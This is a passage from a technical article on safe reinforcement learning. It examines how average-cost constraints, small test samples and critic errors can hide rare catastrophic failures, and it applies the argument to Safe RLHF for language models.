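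The other two methods use the distribution of episode costs. EVO fits a statistical model to the highest-cost episodes. SteinGate compares each batch of episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe, and when the batch's costs appear too high, the next update ignores the reward and only reduces cost. Both methods are safer but earn less reward. On the car's Goal task, episodes within the limit earned an average of 22.9 under constrained policy optimisation, 12.7 under SteinGate and 3.2 under EVO. An episode within the limit can still contain up to 25 violations.

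Average costs can also hide a failed training run. Liu and colleagues trained five policies per method and tested each on 100 episodes. On the half-cheetah velocity task, they report that SAC-Lag, a standard method, had an average cost of 195 with a standard deviation of 389. Almost exactly these figures would result if four of the five policies never broke the speed limit and the fifth broke it at 976 of the 1,000 steps. The rewards fit the same pattern, with one policy earning about 10,000 and the other four about 1,600. If so, one training run in five produced a policy that ignored the limit.

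### How often runs fail

Wagener and colleagues counted failures during and after training on two simulated robots. One earned reward for driving fast around a circle but had to stay in a strip narrower than the circle, and the other was a half-cheetah with one body part that had to stay between two heights. They compared their own backup-policy method with three methods that limit expected cost: constrained policy optimisation, an adjusted penalty weight, and the same method with a learned critic that blocks dangerous actions. They used ten seeds for the first robot and eight for the second. On the half-cheetah, the backup-policy method had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the other three.

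However, avoiding violations in training didn't guarantee a safe policy. In one version, the half-cheetah's backup took over whenever a simple prediction put the body part outside the allowed range at the next step. The agent had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once Wagener and colleagues removed the backup. They think the rule sometimes blocked every available action, so the agent couldn't learn a permitted alternative. A rule based on planning 16 steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the backup.

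For their tasks with a target to reach and unsafe states to avoid, Pan and colleagues report the average cost (energy, for example) of successful runs, unsuccessful runs and all runs. The share of unsuccessful runs can be calculated from these three averages. On the hopper task, RESPO, a cost-constrained method, averaged 72.27 on successful runs, 96.04 on unsuccessful runs and 73.41 overall, so about 4.8% of its runs were unsuccessful. The next table compares RESPO with Pan and colleagues' own method, RAPCPO.

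| Task | Unsuccessful runs, RESPO | Unsuccessful runs, RAPCPO | Average cost, RESPO | Average cost, RAPCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 20% | 21% | 133 | 62 |
| FixedWing | 8% | 11% | 78 | 37 |
| Hopper, with noise | 5% | 9% | 73 | 43 |
| Half-cheetah, with noise | 16% | 22% | 82 | 43 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that RAPCPO succeeds more often than every baseline on the two noisy tasks, but judging by their cost figures, RESPO did better on both. For RAPCPO, the success rates implied by cost are within about two percentage points of the reported rates on three tasks and within about four on the hopper. RAPCPO's clear advantage is that it roughly halves the cost.

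Runs that never reach the target also count as unsuccessful, so an unsuccessful run isn't always a disaster. By the same calculation, two stricter cost-constrained methods, Sauté and CPPO, were unsuccessful in 48% to 65% of runs. Pan and colleagues explain that these methods often kept costs low by staying somewhere safe and never finishing. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether the baselines met their limit of 0 on unsafe steps.

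The baselines in the same experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, and Pan and colleagues found that these baselines performed much worse at 0.999. This is consistent with theory, which predicts slower convergence for discount factors close to 1. But the result doesn't separate early failures from late ones, so it doesn't show whether discounting hid late failures in practice.

Moss and colleagues report failure frequency against a stated target, so their results are the easiest to interpret. Their planner searches over possible futures and uses a neural network to predict the probability of failure. They ran it 100 times on each of three simulated tasks: working out an agent's position and stopping at the right place, keeping an aircraft out of a near collision, and injecting carbon dioxide underground without a leak.

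| Task | Target failure probability | Failed runs | Failed runs with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the right place | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Avoiding a near collision | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Storing carbon dioxide | 5% | 5% | 69% |

The last column comes from a version that allows only actions with an estimated failure probability below the target. If no action qualifies, this rule gives every action the same score and the choice is arbitrary. The full planner avoids this by loosening the threshold at each point in the search until at least one action qualifies. It may therefore accept an action whose estimated failure probability is above the target, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the final failure probability can also deviate from the target.

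The planner also treats failing now and failing later as independent. For the robot in the earlier example, which stands still and may be in a restricted area, this would overstate the risk, so the planner would err toward caution.

### Checking a small probability

Suppose a policy has a failure probability p in each run, and testers see no failure in n independent runs. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%, and the boundary is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this gives

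p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a clean record in n runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure in n runs and to about 6.3/n with two. At 1,000 steps per episode, three million runs take three billion steps, 300 times as many as Chemingui and colleagues used to train each policy.

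By this standard, the tests of Moss and colleagues' planner are encouraging but can't confirm that it meets its targets. The aircraft had no near collisions in 100 runs, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure probability, above the 1% target. The upper bounds for the other two tasks are about 5% (target 1%) and 10% (target 5%).

Methods that check safety during training have even less data. *SteinGate* bases each decision on 16 episodes for the Goal tasks and 40 for the Circle tasks. At 95% confidence, 16 episodes without a violation rule out only violation probabilities above 17%, and 40 rule out those above 7%. The method works well because it uses the whole distribution of costs, which gives some warning when a policy's costs rise towards 25. There is no such warning before a rare catastrophe, and a batch of 16 episodes will usually not contain one.

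The runs also have to be independent, and the number of independent runs depends on whether the testers want to draw conclusions about the trained policies or about the training method. One of Liu and colleagues' methods had an average cost of 0.0 on the half-cheetah task, with a standard deviation of 0.0. To one decimal place, these figures allow at most one costly step in all 500 test episodes, so the average failure probability of the five policies is below about 1%. But a designer who wants to train a new policy with the same method has only five examples of what training produces. Even if all five are good, the chance that the next training run goes wrong could still be 45%.

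The rule also assumes that the testers fix the policy before they start. If they test one policy after another until one has no failures, the bound no longer holds. A policy with a failure probability of 3/n passes a test of n runs 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 20 such policies passes is 64%.

Testers need fewer runs if they make dangerous conditions more common in simulation. Suppose a drone crashes only in a strong gust, which occurs in one flight out of 10,000. Testers can simulate 1,000 flights with a strong gust. If 20 of them crash, the estimated failure probability is 2% of 1/10,000, or two in a million. They would have needed about ten million ordinary flights to see as many crashes. The calculation depends on knowing how common strong gusts are, and it misses any cause of failure the testers didn't think of.

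### When the critic's error is larger than the limit

Many algorithms estimate the failure probability with a learned critic instead of from complete runs, and the critic's error can easily be larger than a small limit. Suppose a run has a cost of 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, the probability of failure is 0.1%, and a network learns to predict this cost by minimising the average squared error. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 0.001, while the correct prediction of 0.001 gives an error of 0.000999. Training therefore barely favours the correct prediction, even though a limit enforced with a prediction of 0 has no effect.

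Moss and colleagues train their failure predictor with cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes mistakes more heavily the more confident they are. If the true probability of failure is one in a thousand, predicting one in a million gives an average loss about 75% higher than predicting the true value. But any network needs examples of failure to learn from, and 1,000 runs at this risk contain one failure on average.

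Small errors can also add up over a run, as in the bound by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. The theorem by Wagener and colleagues multiplies the critic's error by about 200 when γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.00005 is enough to use up their limit of 0.01. Their method also allows actions that are riskier than the backup policy's by up to a set threshold, which the theorem multiplies by 100. The threshold was 0.08 with the learned critic and 0.2 for planning with the half-cheetah. The resulting bounds on the failure probability are 800% and 2,000%, so the safety of these policies doesn't follow from the theorem.

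Liu and colleagues try to correct the critic during training. They subtract the average discounted cost of recent episodes from its average prediction and treat the difference as a constant error. They call this a heuristic, because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time. A leftover error of 1 is only 4% of a limit of 25, but the same relative accuracy for a limit of 0.001 would require an error of 0.00004, and the recent episodes would usually contain no failure to compare the critic's predictions with.

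### Language models

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues also trained a language model under an expected-cost limit. They asked people which of two responses was more harmful and used the answers to train a cost model, which gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible, using a penalty weight to keep the average score below a limit. This score measures the degree of harm rather than whether a catastrophe occurred, and because it can be negative, Markov's inequality doesn't apply. For example, 999 responses scoring −1 and one scoring 500 average about −0.5, which meets a limit of 0. A developer could instead assign a cost of 1 to catastrophic responses and 0 to all others, but would then need a classifier with an error rate below the limit. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless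 responses, even a model that never produces a catastrophic response has an expected cost of 0.001.
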